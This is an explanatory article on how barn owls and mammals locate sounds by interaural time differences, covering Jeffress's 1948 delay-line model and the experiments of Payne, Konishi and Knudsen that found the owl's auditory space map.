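# Barn owl sound localization and the Jeffress model: does a theory stated in advance speed up the discovery of a brain circuit?

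## How two ears locate a sound

Sound localization is the ability to tell by ear where a sound comes from. Humans, cats, owls and many other animals do it largely by comparing the sound at their two ears. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a little sooner than the right, and is often a little louder there. The time difference is at most about 700 millionths of a second in humans, and for decades nobody knew how nerve cells could measure differences this small. In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could do it. About forty years later, researchers described a circuit much like his in the barn owl, a nocturnal hunter that finds its prey by hearing. From 2001, recordings in small mammals contradicted parts of Jeffress's scheme.

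### Why the brain has to compute direction

The lens of the eye projects an image onto the retina, so light from neighbouring places falls on neighbouring receptors, and the brain receives a more or less ready-made map of space. Touch works in much the same way. In *A matter of time*, Joris and Yin contrast these senses with hearing, in which the ear analyses frequency and the brain has to work out position from indirect evidence. The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the ear with a membrane running along it. Each stretch of the membrane vibrates most to a different frequency, with high notes near the entrance and low ones at the far end. A 500 Hz tone moves the same stretch of each cochlea whether it comes from the left or the right. The nerve fibres leaving each stretch respond most strongly to that stretch's frequency, which is why an auditory neuron has a "best frequency". It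 can't have a best direction in the horizontal plane until signals from the two ears meet.

Comparing the sound at the two ears provides two kinds of evidence about its location. The interaural time difference, or ITD, is the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears, and it grows as the source moves from straight ahead towards one side. The interaural level difference is the difference in the sound's intensity at the two ears, which arises because the head casts an acoustic shadow over the far ear. The shadow is much stronger at high frequencies, because long, low-frequency waves bend round the head and lose almost no intensity. In humans the level difference becomes useful above roughly 1.3 kHz, according to Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*. Even very small animals can have large level differences if they hear high enough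 frequencies. Grothe and Pecka give the example of a bat whose head produces ITDs of no more than about 50 microseconds (µs) but sizeable level differences at 35 kHz.

The barn owl's ears sit asymmetrically on its head, behind a ruff of stiff facial feathers. As a result, level differences vary mainly with the height of the source, while ITDs vary almost entirely with its horizontal direction. The owl therefore relies on timing to judge horizontal direction, even at frequencies where a mammal would use level.

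### How head size limits the time difference

The size of the head limits the ITD. For a head idealized as a hard sphere with an ear on each side, the largest ITD for low-frequency sound is 3*a*/*v*, where *a* is the radius of the head and *v* the speed of sound. This occurs when the source is directly to one side. Hartmann and Macaulay (2014), in *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences*, use a typical human radius of 8.75 cm and a speed of 34,400 cm per second and get 763 µs. At high frequencies the limit is about 14 per cent lower, so about 700 µs is a fair round number for a person.

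An animal's physiological range is the range of ITDs its head can produce. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* (Harper, Scott and colleagues, 2014) collects measurements for several mammals. *Combination of Interaural Level and Time Difference in Azimuthal Sound Localization* (Kettler, Griebel and colleagues, 2017) reports measurements for the barn owl, made with microphones in the ear canals.

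| Animal | Largest ITD, to either side (µs) |
|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 |
| Gerbil | 120 |
| Barn owl | 250 |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 |
| Cat | 250–325 |
| Macaque | 470–575 |
| Human | 690 |

The cat's figure is less settled than the table suggests. Joris and Yin use 400 µs, while Benichoux, Fontaine and colleagues (2015), in *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears*, use about 350 µs. The figure is uncertain partly because the ITD from a fixed source changes somewhat with the frequency of the sound and with reflections from the animal's body and the ground. The difference matters because much of the later argument concerns neurons that respond best to ITDs outside the physiological range, and the limit chosen determines which neurons count as outside it.

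People can tell apart ITDs that differ by only 10 to 20 µs, although a neuron's electrical impulse, the action potential, lasts about a millisecond, at least 50 times as long. *Spatial Stream Segregation by Cats* gives a similar acuity for cats, around 25 µs. The same acuity gives a cat less spatial precision than a person, because its smaller head produces a narrower range of ITDs for the same range of directions. An owl needs even finer acuity to match a cat's spatial precision, because near the midline its ITD changes by only 2.8 µs for each degree that the source moves. *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010) reports that barn owls and humans can both resolve sounds about 2 degrees apart, which for the owl is an ITD difference of less than 6 µs.

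### How neurons keep time

The brain can compare when a sound reaches each ear because phase locking preserves the sound's timing in the auditory nerve. A pure tone is a regular rise and fall in air pressure, and auditory nerve fibres tend to fire at one fixed point in each cycle, such as just after the pressure peaks. A single fibre may skip many cycles, but it fires at about the same point in the cycle each time, and many fibres together mark the cycles quite faithfully. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 µs before the right, the impulses from the left ear also run 100 µs early.

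Impulses from the two sides then converge on neurons that act as coincidence detectors, firing most when inputs from both ears arrive together. Suppose impulses take 100 µs longer to reach one of these neurons from the left ear than from the right. This difference is the neuron's internal delay. Impulses from a sound straight ahead will arrive 100 µs apart. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 µs before the right, the earlier start cancels the internal delay and the impulses arrive together. The ITD at which the neuron fires most, here 100 µs with the left ear leading, is its best delay. Physiologists measure it by playing sounds through earphones, shifting the timing of one ear's signal in small steps and counting the neuron's impulses at each step.

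Specialists agree that the brain uses coincidence detection and internal delays, but they disagree about what produces the delays (Jeffress thought it was the length of the nerve fibres) and how the rest of the brain reads the result.

### Why a repeating tone is ambiguous

Phase locking makes the ITD of a steady tone ambiguous, because a neuron that receives one impulse per cycle cannot register which cycle the impulse belongs to. At 5 kHz a cycle lasts 200 µs, so if a steady tone is delayed by 200 µs at one ear, its peaks line up with those at the other ear just as they would with no delay. A coincidence detector therefore responds the same way to ITDs of −200, 0, 200 and 400 µs.

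The interaural phase difference is the ITD expressed as a fraction of one cycle, and it equals the ITD multiplied by the frequency. An ITD of 100 µs is half a cycle at 5 kHz but only a twentieth of a cycle at 500 Hz. At half a cycle, a lead at the left ear is indistinguishable from a lead at the right. Beyond half a cycle, the phase difference indicates the wrong side. For example, a 1 kHz tone that leads by 700 µs at the right ear has the same phase difference as one that leads by 300 µs at the left. Hartmann and Macaulay report that human listeners hearing a steady tone usually follow this misleading ongoing phase, even though the first wavefront reaches the correct ear first.

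Kettler and colleagues showed that owls turn towards phantom sources. They trained two barn owls to turn their heads towards brief sounds and played them 5 kHz tones through earphones, equally loud in both ears. At this frequency, an ITD of 100 µs matches both a source 35 degrees to the right and a phantom source 35 degrees to the left. Averaged over the ITDs tested, the birds turned to the phantom about half the time.

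Two cues helped the owls tell the true source from a phantom. The first was a wider band of frequencies. At 5 kHz, where the cycle is 200 µs, a true ITD of 100 µs also fits −100 and 300 µs. At 4 kHz, where the cycle is 250 µs, the alternatives are −150 and 350 µs. Only the true value fits both frequencies, so neurons that combine several frequencies can identify it. With bandwidths above 3 kHz, both owls turned to the true source about 90 per cent of the time. The second cue was the difference in level between the ears. Tones from real loudspeakers fooled the owls less often than equally loud tones in earphones, and when the experimenters set the level difference to match the phantom's position, the owls mostly turned to the phantom. Two owls is a small sample, though the experiments included about 11,000 trials.

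### What separates owls from mammals

Barn owls use ITDs at about 3 to 9 kHz, while mammals mostly use them below 1.5 kHz. In humans the cut-off is abrupt. In *Testing a dominance-region hypothesis for interaural time discrimination*, Freyman, Zobel and Zurek (2026) asked six listeners which way a tone had shifted between two presentations. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time up to 1.3 kHz, but less than 60 per cent of the time at 1.5 kHz (guessing would give 50 per cent).

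It is still unclear why mammals stop there. Ambiguity begins at a lower frequency for a larger head, so mammals may have evolved to stop using the cue where it had become misleading. Across a dozen species, the highest usable frequency does fall as the largest possible ITD rises. But Hartmann and Macaulay calculate that for a human head a source at the side becomes ambiguous at about 655 Hz, and people still use the phase of tones up to about 1.4 kHz, which would fit a head half the adult diameter. Hartmann and Macaulay suggest that the limit may date from smaller-headed ancestors or from infancy, which is possible but hard to test.

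Whatever its cause, the difference in frequency has a large consequence for single neurons. As the ITD of a tone changes, a coincidence detector's firing rises and falls once per cycle of the sound. To a first approximation the rate is proportional to

1 + cos(2π × frequency × (ITD − best delay)).

For an owl neuron that responds to 5 kHz and has a best delay of zero, moving the sound about 18 degrees from straight ahead changes the delay by 50 µs and halves the firing rate. The rate reaches its minimum at 100 µs. For a gerbil neuron that responds to 500 Hz and also has a best delay of zero, a cycle lasts 2,000 µs, but the gerbil's head produces delays of at most 120 µs. Moving the source from straight ahead all the way to one side therefore lowers the rate by less than 4 per cent. Real neurons have somewhat sharper peaks than the cosine assumed here, but the gerbil neuron's rate would still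 change far less than the owl neuron's.

So an owl's brain can tell a lot about where a sound is from which neurons are most active, provided that it deals with the phantoms. A gerbil's brain can tell very little this way, because neurons with different best delays inside the physiological range would all fire at nearly the same rate. Carr and MacLeod conclude that for most low-frequency neurons the slope of the curve should matter more than its peak. Cats and humans, with wider heads, fall somewhere in between. A circuit that suits an owl might therefore be a poor design for a gerbil, even though both animals seem to solve the same problem.

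### Where the signals meet

In mammals, the auditory nerve from each ear ends in the cochlear nucleus on the same side of the brainstem. Timing signals from both sides then run to the medial superior olive, which contains the coincidence detectors and is only three synapses (junctions between nerve cells) from the receptors in the ear. The neighbouring lateral superior olive compares sound levels at the two ears. Both send their output to the inferior colliculus, a midbrain auditory centre. Because the medial superior olive is difficult to record from, much of what physiologists know about mammalian ITD neurons comes from the inferior colliculus.

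In birds, timing signals from each ear pass through the nucleus magnocellularis, part of the cochlear nucleus, and first meet in the nucleus laminaris, the counterpart of the mammalian medial superior olive. A separate pathway compares sound levels between the ears in the lateral lemniscus, further up the brainstem. Neurons in the external nucleus of the inferior colliculus combine timing and level information across many frequencies and respond to sounds from particular places. They send signals to the optic tectum, which also receives input from the eyes.

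"Counterpart" here means that the structures do a similar job, not that they share an origin. Grothe and Pecka argue from fossils and anatomy that eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and of mammals, more than 200 million years ago. Early mammals were smaller than laboratory mice and heard mainly high frequencies, so level differences were the useful cue. On this account, their descendants adapted the level circuit to timing only later, as some of them grew larger and began to hear low sounds. The ancestors of birds were large animals that heard low frequencies and used timing from the start. If that is right, finding a circuit in the owl was not enough reason to assume that cats have it too.

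Jeffress knew none of this in 1948. When physiologists first recorded neurons sensitive to ITD in the 1960s, they already had a worked-out proposal for what such neurons might be doing. Did having the theory first shorten the search for the circuit, or would they have found it about as soon anyway?

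## 1948: Jeffress proposes delay lines and coincidence detectors

Jeffress proposed his circuit in *A place theory of sound localization*, a five-page article in the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology*. He was a professor of psychology at the University of Texas with a first degree in physics. The University of St Andrews' teaching page *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* describes the mechanism as "originally completely hypothetical". In *Sound localization and delay lines*, McAlpine and Grothe stress that he developed the model to account for the abilities of human listeners, not those of owls or laboratory mammals.

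### What Jeffress had to go on

The earliest theories of sound localization relied on loudness. In 1879 Steinhauser proposed that people judge a sound's direction from the difference in its intensity at the two ears. According to *Early Studies of Binocular and Binaural Directions*, he used trigonometry to work out how the outer ears would produce this difference.

The physicist Lord Rayleigh found that the intensity theory worked for high sounds. In *On our Perception of Sound Direction* (1907), he describes standing with one ear towards falling water and stopping that ear with a hand. The sound in the far ear was feeble, but it became much louder when he held out his other hand, even at arm's length, to reflect the water's noise into that ear. So the far ear was in a deep acoustic shadow. The head casts little shadow for low notes, and the intensity theory explained these less well. When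 Rayleigh listened to two low-pitched tuning forks slightly out of tune with each other, one at each ear, the sound seemed to move from side to side as the phase difference between them changed. Listeners evidently used timing, at least for low sounds.

Two ideas about neurons were also already known. One was that the timing of impulses carries information. Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, trace it from nineteenth-century "telephone" theories of hearing to theories of pitch in the early twentieth century. The other was that a neuron can combine inputs that arrive together, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had used in their 1943 model of neural logic. Jeffress combined the two ideas in a circuit that converts timing into place. Cariani and Baker class the circuit as combining temporal coding with "channel" coding, in which the meaning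 of a signal depends on which neuron fires.

### How the circuit works

The circuit begins with phase-locked impulses from each ear. An axon from the left ear runs along a row of neurons and sends a branch to each. An axon from the right ear runs along the same row from the other end. Neurons at one end therefore have a short path from the left ear and a long one from the right, and the reverse is true at the other end. Burger and Rubel call this gradient in axon length the crucial feature of the model.

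Each neuron in the row is a coincidence detector, which fires when impulses from the two ears arrive together and add up. Jeffress called this "summation", according to Joris and van der Heijden in *Early binaural hearing*. When a sound reaches the left ear first, the impulses from that ear start earlier and meet those from the right ear at a neuron with a longer path from the left. A larger ITD moves the meeting point further along the row, so the position of the most active neuron gives the ITD and therefore the sound's direction. Joris and Yin call this a time-to-place conversion.

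Suppose impulses travel along these axons at 5 metres per second. This is an illustrative speed, not one that Jeffress measured. An extra 0.5 mm of axon then takes

0.0005 m ÷ 5 m/s = 0.0001 s = 100 µs,

which is enough to offset an ITD of 100 µs. The table follows a sound that leads by 100 µs at the left ear through a row of five neurons. It counts time from the moment when the impulse from the left ear enters the row. The last two columns apply the cosine formula for a coincidence detector's firing rate to a 500 Hz tone and a 5 kHz tone.

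| Neuron | Extra axon from left / right (mm) | Impulse arrives from left / right (µs) | Gap (µs) | Firing at 500 Hz (% of maximum) | Firing at 5 kHz (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 300 | 300 | 79 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 50 / 250 | 200 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 100 / 200 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 150 / 150 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.00 / 0 | 200 / 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |

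Only neuron 4, whose path from the left ear is 0.5 mm longer than its path from the right, receives both impulses at once. At 5 kHz neuron 2 fires just as much, because the impulses reach it 200 µs apart, which is exactly one cycle of the tone. The phantom source therefore appears as a second peak in the row. At 500 Hz there is only one peak, but it is very broad. A row long enough for a human head would give more contrast, since a neuron whose internal delay is wrong by 700 µs would fire at only about a fifth of its maximum.

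The distances are plausible for a brainstem. At 5 metres per second, the largest human ITD of about 700 µs corresponds to 3.5 mm of extra axon, and a just noticeable difference of 10 µs corresponds to 0.05 mm. Only the difference in length between the two paths matters, but the timing must still be precise. In mammals, about 4 milliseconds pass between a sound and the response of the medial superior olive, according to Joris and van der Heijden. An error of 1 per cent in the travel time from one ear would shift the best delay by 40 µs.

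Jeffress drew axons of graded length from both ears, but Joris and Yin point out that a gradient on one side is enough. If all the axons from the right ear were the same length, the row of detectors would still cover every ITD, but it would have to be twice as long because each step along it would change only one of the two paths.

Each row handles one band of frequencies, and the full model combines many rows into a sheet with best frequency along one side and best delay along the other. A sound containing many frequencies produces a peak at the same best delay in every row, so the true peaks form a straight line across the sheet. The phantom peaks don't, so a later stage can find the true source by adding up activity along straight lines.

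### The same circuit as a correlation

Joris and Yin describe the 1948 model as qualitative, but it has a simple mathematical equivalent. Let *L*(*t*) be the chance that an impulse from the left ear enters the row at time *t*, and *R*(*t*) the same for the right ear. Let τ be a neuron's internal delay, the extra time that impulses take to reach it from the left. At time *t* the neuron receives the left ear's signal as it was at *t* − τ. If the two sets of impulses are random apart from their rates, the chance that one arrives from each side at the same moment is the product of the two chances. Adding these products up over time gives the expected number of coincidences, apart from a constant:

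*C*(τ) = ∫ *L*(*t* − τ) *R*(*t*) d*t*.

This is the cross-correlation of the two signals at delay τ. It measures how well one signal matches the other after a shift of τ. Each neuron computes the function at its own delay, so the row computes it across a range of delays.

To see why the peak gives the ITD, suppose the sound is identical at the two ears except that it reaches the right ear later. Then *R*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − ITD), and

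*C*(τ) = ∫ *L*(*t* − τ) *L*(*t* − ITD) d*t*.

A signal matches itself best when there is no shift between the copies, so *C* is largest when τ = ITD. For a steady tone, with *L*(*t*) proportional to 1 + cos(2π*ft*), the average number of coincidences is proportional to

1 + ½ cos(2π*f*(τ − ITD)).

This has the same shape as the cosine formula in the table, with shallower troughs. The troughs deepen when impulses bunch more tightly within each cycle. Physiologists measure this bunching as vector strength, which is 0 when impulses are spread evenly across the cycle and 1 when they all fall at the same point. Joris and van der Heijden report that vector strength rarely exceeds 0.9 in the auditory nerve, but that some neurons in the cochlear nucleus, the next stage, reach almost 1 for tones up to nearly 1 kHz. Jeffress could not have known about this tighter bunching, which his circuit would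 need.

Joris and van der Heijden also explain that the same correlation curve can show either how a single neuron's firing changes as an experimenter varies the ITD or how activity varies along a row of neurons while the ITD stays fixed. The two readings are equivalent only if the neurons are alike except for their delays. Physiologists nearly always measure the first kind of curve and have to infer the second.

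The equation is an idealization. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* (2010) argues that when impulses are precisely timed and not random, the neuron is better described as detecting "similarity" than cross-correlation, and that this similarity includes both the sound's level and its timing.

Even so, the correlation form allowed psychologists to test the model on people without knowing anything about the neurons. One test concerns an effect that Ira Hirsh and J. C. R. Licklider each reported in 1948. Their listeners tried to hear a tone in noise that was identical at both ears. Inverting a low-frequency tone at one ear let them detect it at a level about 13 decibels lower, or roughly a twentieth of the power.

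In Jeffress's array, noise that is identical at the two ears produces a perfect match at the neuron with zero internal delay. Adding the same tone to both ears leaves the match perfect. Adding an inverted tone to one ear makes the match imperfect, and the resulting drop in coincidences reveals the tone. Models based on cross-correlation later predicted many other results with human listeners, and *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* counts this success as one of the main supports for delay lines. The success is good evidence that the brain does something like correlation, but much weaker evidence for delay lines, because the cross-correlation equation is the same whatever causes the internal delay τ.

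### Five claims in one model

What researchers now call the Jeffress model combines five claims:

1. Neurons with input from both ears act as coincidence detectors.
2. Differences in axon length produce their internal delays.
3. The neurons lie in order of best delay, forming a map.
4. Best delays fill the animal's physiological range in every frequency band.
5. The rest of the brain reads a sound's direction from the position of the most active neurons.

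Any of the last four could be false while coincidence detection remained true. A delay could arise in the cochlea or at a synapse instead of in an axon. Axons of different lengths could end on neurons in a jumbled order. This would lose no information as long as later stages received each neuron's output separately and had the right connections for its best delay. A map makes the wiring tidier and is easier for an anatomist to recognize. Even a perfect map would not show how the brain uses it. McAlpine and Grothe note that barn owls, which seem to fit the model best, might still judge direction from the slopes of their neurons' tuning curves rather than the peaks.

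Later modellers probably contributed a good deal to the claim about the range of best delays. Joris and Yin describe an equal range at all frequencies as a common assumption in the Jeffress model. The assumption makes sense if the circuit only has to locate one sound in a quiet place, because delays longer than the head can produce would serve no purpose.

Human listeners behave as if their internal delays extend beyond the largest ITD the head can produce. In 1956 Jeffress, Hugh Blodgett and William Wilbanks found that people still hear a sound on the leading side when earphones deliver ITDs above that limit. Joris and van der Heijden cite later experiments suggesting internal delays of up to 2 or 3 milliseconds, several times the limit. They argue that long delays are useful in ordinary surroundings, where echoes and competing sounds briefly create large time differences. If so, best delays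 outside the physiological range are evidence against the usual form of the model but not against a bank of internal delays.

Specialists also disagree about which of the model's claims is essential. Joris and Yin consider the map the central tenet and axonal delays the underlying mechanism. Joris and van der Heijden include both in the central tenet, which they define as axonal delay lines that produce a map. McAlpine and Grothe consider a more lenient reading, on which the model holds as long as individual neurons signal direction by being tuned to particular ITDs, whatever creates the delay. They reject this reading as a defence of the model in mammals, but on other grounds.

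These definitions lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an animal has coincidence detectors tuned to a wide range of ITDs, but inhibition delays the signals and there is no map. Jeffress was right about that animal under the lenient definition, but wrong about the main point under the other two. Anyone who credits the theory with speeding up a discovery has to say which parts of it the discoverers used.

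### What the model left open

The model does not account for loudness. Neurons tend to fire earlier in response to louder sounds, so when a sound is louder at one ear, the impulses from that ear come earlier. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* reports considerable difficulty making the Jeffress circuit work with model neurons and realistic sounds, because differences in loudness always accompany differences in arrival time. The circuit also gives only a sound's horizontal direction, so its height has to be determined from other cues.

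Reflections and competing sources make the signals at the two ears less alike. According to *A Neural Model of Auditory Space Compatible with Human Perception*, people then report a split image, with one part near each ear. In Jeffress's array, the peak should spread out, which might suggest a blurred sound near the middle. The coincidence detectors might still contain the information needed to explain the split image, but reading the sound's location from the peak alone doesn't explain it.

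The timing of a single neuron's firing is also unreliable, which a diagram with one axon from each ear doesn't show. The usual answer, given in a 1999 Physics Today article, is that many neurons carry the timing in parallel. Estimates of the number needed range from 6 to 40 for each third of an octave. These small numbers suggest that the acuity of human listeners is compatible with noisy neurons.

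It is harder to explain how the axons would come to have the right lengths. At the speed used above, a tuning error of 10 µs corresponds to only 0.05 mm of axon, and the range of ITDs changes as the head grows. McAlpine and Grothe note that fine adjustment during development would mean pruning or lengthening axon branches under a delay-line scheme, whereas a scheme based on inhibition could just change the strength of synapses.

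### The older idea of comparing two sides

In 1930, 18 years before Jeffress's proposal, the Hungarian physicist Georg von Békésy suggested how the brain might turn timing into direction. He proposed a population of nerve cells that both ears can excite. Excitation from the left ear puts a cell in a "left" state, and excitation from the right ear puts it in a "right" state. When sound reaches the left ear first, excitation from that side has longer to spread and captures more cells. The brain judges direction by comparing the number of cells in each state, regardless of which cells they are.

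Willem van Bergeijk revived the idea in 1962 and gave it a more realistic anatomy. He replaced the single population with two brainstem nuclei, one on each side, and used excitation and inhibition to make their activity depend on which ear the sound reached first. As a sound moves to one side, activity rises in one nucleus and falls in the other.

This scheme depends on comparing the two sides. If the brain monitored only one nucleus, a sound growing louder would be hard to tell from a sound moving sideways, since both would increase the activity. Comparing the sides can distinguish the two cases because a louder sound raises activity on both, while a change of direction alters the difference between them. In Jeffress's scheme, a louder sound might make every neuron in the row fire more, but the most active neuron would stay in the same place.

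The two theories predict different things about single neurons. Jeffress's requires many neurons with different best delays, and its usual form puts those delays within the range that the head can produce. A two-sided comparison needs no map. It can work with two broadly tuned groups of neurons whose activity changes steeply near the midline, even if their peaks lie at ITDs that the animal never hears. Listening experiments of the kind available in 1948 couldn't easily distinguish the theories, because both could explain why a sound that reaches the left ear slightly earlier seems to come from slightly left of centre. By the time physiologists had enough evidence from neurons to test them, most models of hearing with two ears followed Jeffress, and the two-sided comparison returned to prominence only in 2001, after recordings from guinea pigs.

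## 1963 to 2001: how the barn owl's map of space and timing circuit were found

McAlpine and Grothe attribute the long dominance of Jeffress's model partly to three decades of barn owl research by Masakazu Konishi and his colleagues, most of it at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The research grew out of ethology, the study of how animals behave in nature, and began with the question of how an owl catches a mouse it can't see.

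### Catching mice in the dark

In 1963 the biologist Roger Payne described his thesis work on barn owls to the International Congress of Ethology in Leiden. Konishi had just finished a doctorate on birdsong, and in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* he dates his interest in owls to this talk.

Payne (1971) describes the experiments in full in *Acoustic Location of Prey by Barn Owls Tyto Alba*. Payne and his colleague W. Drury released a hand-raised owl in a sealed room with dry leaves on the floor. To check that the room was dark, they left half a sheet of photographic film on the floor for an hour and compared it with the other half. For three nights the owl ignored a mouse rustling in the leaves. On the fourth it caught the mouse at the first attempt. Over the next few days it struck 16 times from at least 12 feet (3.7 m) away and missed four times, never by more than 2 inches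 (5 cm), which is an error of about 0.8 degrees at 12 feet. The owl always waited for the rustling to stop before it took off, so it must have remembered where the sound had come from.

Payne and Drury then dragged a wad of paper through the leaves, and the owl struck that too, which ruled out smell and body heat. In a later test, Payne tied a leaf to a mouse's tail, and the owl hit the leaf. When the experimenters plugged one of the owl's ears with cotton, the owl flew towards the mouse but landed about 18 inches (46 cm) short. It caught the same mouse after they removed the plug.

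Payne thought the owl relied mainly on loudness. He put a microphone where the eardrum would be in the heads of dead owls and moved a loudspeaker around them. Above 8.5 kHz, each ear picked up very little from certain directions, and the edges of these regions were sharp. The pattern for the right ear lay 10 to 15 degrees higher than that for the left. An owl that turned its head until every frequency was as loud as possible in both ears would therefore face the mouse. Payne accepted that arrival times might also help and left later experiments to determine how much.

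### Loudspeakers instead of mice

Konishi moved to Princeton in 1966, and a local bird watcher soon brought him three nestling barn owls. One died. The other two were a male and a female, and they raised young twice a year regardless of the season, apparently because a nearby drug company supplied plenty of free mice. Konishi noticed that the males were whiter than the females, so he could put together more breeding pairs. He took 21 home-bred owls with him when he left for Caltech in 1975.

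At Princeton, Konishi trained three owls to strike loudspeakers in the dark for meat. *How the Owl Tracks Its Prey* (Konishi, 1973) describes a floor of 100 padded plates, laid out like a chessboard, with a switch under each to record where the bird landed. Loudspeakers let him change one property of the sound at a time. Noise covering 5.5 to 9.5 kHz was enough for the owls to strike accurately, and adding other frequencies did not help.

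He also found that the owls corrected their course in flight. One owl hit the four plates around the target in 46 of 58 trials when the sound lasted until landing, but in only 17 of 86 when the sound stopped at take-off. In other trials Konishi switched the sound to a second loudspeaker while the owl was in the air. The owl turned its head towards the new source even when the sound lasted only 10 milliseconds, which is too short for a bird to start moving its head, let alone search for the loudest position. This was a serious problem for Payne's theory, and so was the owls' ability to manage without the very high frequencies that the theory required.

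On timing, however, Konishi concluded that owls did not seem to use phase to locate tones, at least not as people do, a view he later had to abandon. People locate low tones by phase and high tones by level, and they do worst at about 2 to 4 kHz, where neither cue works well. If owls used the same two methods, they should locate low tones well and have a similar weak band, but at higher frequencies because their ears are closer together. Konishi's owls did best at 6 to 9 kHz and worse at 3 and 10 kHz, with no weak band in between. He also broke the tones into beeps, which gave the owls many more onsets to compare, but this made no consistent difference, so level was the best explanation left.

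The argument depended on the assumption that animals cannot use phase when the wavelength is short enough to make the phase ambiguous. This is roughly true of people, but owls can still use phase at those wavelengths.

### The search for a map

Konishi's soundproof chamber at Caltech was not ready when he arrived, so he spent about a year with a colleague, Jack Pettigrew, recording from the owl's visual Wulst, a part of the forebrain that handles sight. The cells were so much like those in a cat's visual cortex that Pettigrew thought a blindfolded physiologist couldn't tell them apart.

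A visual cell has a receptive field, the region of space in which a stimulus makes it respond. Konishi had meant to continue his experiments on behaviour, but he now wondered whether auditory cells might also have receptive fields and form a map of space. He later called the idea naive. The cochlea does not send the brain an image of space, so there was no particular reason to expect a map. Other physiologists had come across auditory neurons with receptive fields, but nobody seemed to have looked for them systematically.

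Herb Adams, an instrument builder at Caltech, made the apparatus, a light semicircular rail that carried a small loudspeaker around the owl's head at a constant distance. Adams was also known for his work on the Viking Mars lander (Ackerman, 2023, *What an Owl Knows*). Caltech's *Authority on the Brains and Behavior of Owls and Songbirds Wins Neuroscience Prize* credits the movable loudspeaker with making the discovery possible. The loudspeaker mattered because the neurons Konishi found respond only when both the time difference and the level difference are right, and a loudspeaker in open space produces natural combinations of the two. With earphones, an experimenter would have had to guess the combination for each neuron.

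Konishi and his first postdoctoral fellow, Eric Knudsen, started in the forebrain. They soon found neurons that fired only when the loudspeaker was in a particular area, but could find no order in how these neurons were arranged. Knudsen (1981) reports in *The Hearing of the Barn Owl* that such neurons make up only about 15 per cent of the cells in Field L, the main auditory area of the forebrain, and often lie scattered among other types.

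Konishi and Knudsen turned next to the midbrain. They had no atlas and felt they couldn't spare an owl to make one, so Konishi cut a frozen owl brain in half with a band saw. Knudsen had studied the auditory midbrain of catfish and could pick out the corresponding area in the owl. His measurements were accurate enough to guide an electrode into a region packed with neurons that had small receptive fields. Konishi and Knudsen named them space-specific neurons.

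Getting back to the same place was difficult. Konishi exposed the midbrain by sucking away the tissue above it, and the experimenters steered by the blood vessels on its surface. The brain often began to pulsate, and slight damage made it swell, so they could not sample at regular intervals. Their fragile electrodes usually recorded only a few neurons before failing. Then one lasted long enough to record some 16 neurons in a single pass, and the order of the receptive fields along its path clearly indicated a map. This was much better evidence than the same number of neurons from several passes, because the experimenters knew the order of the cells even if they were unsure of the cells' exact location in the brain.

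The map lies in the external nucleus of the inferior colliculus. Knudsen and Konishi described the map in *Science* in 1978, a year after their first paper on the receptive fields. According to Knudsen, the right side of the brain covers directions from 60 degrees left to 15 degrees right, and the left side covers the mirror image. Both sides therefore represent the central 30 degrees, and they devote a disproportionate number of neurons to that region. The map covers elevations from 40 degrees above the horizontal at its top to 80 degrees below at its bottom.

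The receptive fields are 7 to 42 degrees wide and usually taller than they are wide. Sounds from a smaller area within each field, 2.5 to 15 degrees wide, produce the strongest response. Making the sound much louder hardly moves the field's edges, and sounds from outside the field suppress the neuron's firing.

In Knudsen's account, the map has only two dimensions, horizontal direction and height, though the biologist Michael Dickinson describes it as three-dimensional in Caltech's obituary of Konishi. It is uncertain whether owls can hear how far away a sound is at all. Payne hung a dead mouse on a net in mid-air and made it rustle. In six of 12 trials, the owl flew past the net and struck the floor beyond it, in line with the mouse. But Payne pointed out that this owl had hunted from the same perch for over a year and might have expected mice to be on the floor.

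The midbrain map that Knudsen and Konishi found represents directions. Jeffress had proposed a map of ITDs, separate for each frequency band, several stages earlier, where signals from the two ears first meet. The midbrain map supports one of Jeffress's claims, that the brain can represent a sound's direction by which neurons are most active, but it gave no evidence for coincidence detectors or delay lines. In 1978, no one knew whether the owl compared phase at all to build its map.

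### How the owl uses timing

Konishi and Knudsen then measured how accurately a perched owl locates sounds. A barn owl's eyes can't move in their sockets, so it turns its whole head towards a noise. The experimenters fixed a small coil of wire to the owl's head and surrounded the perch with magnetic fields, so that any turn of the head changed the current in the coil. One loudspeaker drew the owl's gaze to the front, then a second, movable one played the test sound.

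The owls were accurate to within one or two degrees both horizontally and vertically, whereas people are about three times worse vertically. The owls were just as accurate when the sound ended before the head began to move, so the brain must work out the sound's direction before it turns the head. They were less accurate with sounds further from the midline.

Knudsen distinguishes two timing differences that an owl might use to locate a sound. The sound starts and stops slightly earlier at the nearer ear, and for as long as it lasts, the sound wave at one ear is shifted in time relative to the wave at the other. The brain can measure this ongoing shift many times, but the shift becomes ambiguous at high frequencies. Knudsen estimates that this begins at roughly 3 kHz for the owl, whose ears are about 5 cm apart. The owls could locate much higher tones, so Konishi and Knudsen assumed that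 they were timing the starts and stops.

Andrew Moiseff and Konishi tested this by placing tiny speakers in the owls' ear canals. The sound started and stopped at the same moment in both ears and was equally loud in both. They varied only the ongoing time shift between the ears, in steps as small as 1 µs. Shifts of 10 to 80 µs made the owls turn their heads by roughly the angle that a real source with that ITD would require. They should not have been able to do this if they relied on the sound's starts and stops.

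A test with ordinary loudspeakers also indicated that owls use phase. Owls that heard a 7 or 8 kHz tone from 30 degrees to the right sometimes turned 30 degrees to the left. They could have identified the correct side from the tone's starts and stops, but its phase was about the same for both directions. So owls use phase even when it misleads them, and Konishi's 1973 conclusion was wrong.

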